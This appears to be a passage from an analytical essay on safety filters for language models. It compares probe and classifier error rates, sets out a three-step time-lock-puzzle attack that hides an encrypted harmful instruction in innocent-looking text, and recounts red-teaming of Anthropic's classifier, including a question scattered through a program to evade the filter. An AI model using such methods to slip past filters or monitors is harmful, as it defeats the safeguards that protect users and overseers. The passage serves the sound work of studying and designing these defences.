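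No form of pooling solves the problem of excuses. The ten-token probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a famous break-in worked. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that Kramár and colleagues used as a classifier, missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks but flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions.

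Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by assigning explicit weights to three kinds of error. They weighted the error rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the rate of false alarms on security questions. A designer with other priorities would choose different thresholds for the same probes.

### Filters that are weaker than the model they guard

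A filter normally has to be much cheaper than the model it protects, and this creates a limit that has nothing to do with insertion. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. To solve one, the model has to compute

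r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p · q,

by squaring *r* again and again, *t* times. The creator of the puzzle knows the primes *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut, replacing 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and t = 10, the remainder of 1,024 after division by 24 is 16. The creator only has to compute 2¹⁶ mod 35, which is 16, and anyone who squares ten times gets the same answer. With primes hundreds of digits long, experts believe that there is no shortcut without knowing them.

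The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits.
2. A small language model writes an innocent prompt. Such models choose words partly at random, and the attacker supplies the encrypted bits in place of the random ones.
3. The guarded model works out the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

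A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from innocent text. Monotonicity doesn't help, because the filter would have to flag innocent prompts just as often.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the guarded model in this proof is contrived, since it has to look for hidden messages and follow them. They reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. Anthropic's testers used a mild version of the same idea when they scattered a question through a program, because the guarded model pieced the question together and the filter did not.

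The theorem about prompts doesn't cover filters that read the answer. If people can easily recognise a harmful answer, a filter can too. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for answers whose harm is hard to judge, in which even a filter that runs longer than the model fails. That proof defines harm by a hidden puzzle in the answer, so it shows that such cases can exist, but not that they are common. The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover probes that monitor the model while it acts on the decrypted instruction. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't provide safety without access to the model's internals.

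### Monotone detection or training against attacks

Supporters of monotone detection can point out that it now sacrifices much less accuracy than it used to. The non-negative spam filters of 2018 were much less accurate than ordinary ones, whereas Chen and colleagues' monotone trees detected almost as much spam as ordinary trees. Once attackers adapted, MalSets did better than a similar detector without the robustness guarantee, even though that detector had been retrained on the attackers' samples. A proof of robustness also covers insertions that nobody has tested.

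The case for detectors that read context is that these successes involved malware and account statistics, where added content doesn't make a harmful item harmless. Added text often does, so a monotone detector that catches a scam must also flag every warning or newspaper article that quotes it. When only one request in 10,000 is harmful, these mistakes far outnumber the correct flags.

Training against attacks has produced systems that people find hard to beat. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final design and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the older one and would have refused one request in 2,000.

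That record is impressive but gives no guarantee. Experts outside the testing programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the previous version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Finding one weakness in 198,000 attempts also doesn't prove that the final design is stronger than the older one, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

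For ordinary text, the detector that reads context has to make most of the decisions, because a monotone detector broad enough to replace it would flag too many honest people. A narrow monotone detector can still be worth adding for content that no surrounding words excuse, such as a link to a known phishing page in incoming mail. The designer can measure its false positive rate on legitimate traffic before deploying it. If it flags 0.01% of harmless requests, it adds at most 100 false alarms per million of them, and an attacker cannot remove its flags by inserting more text.
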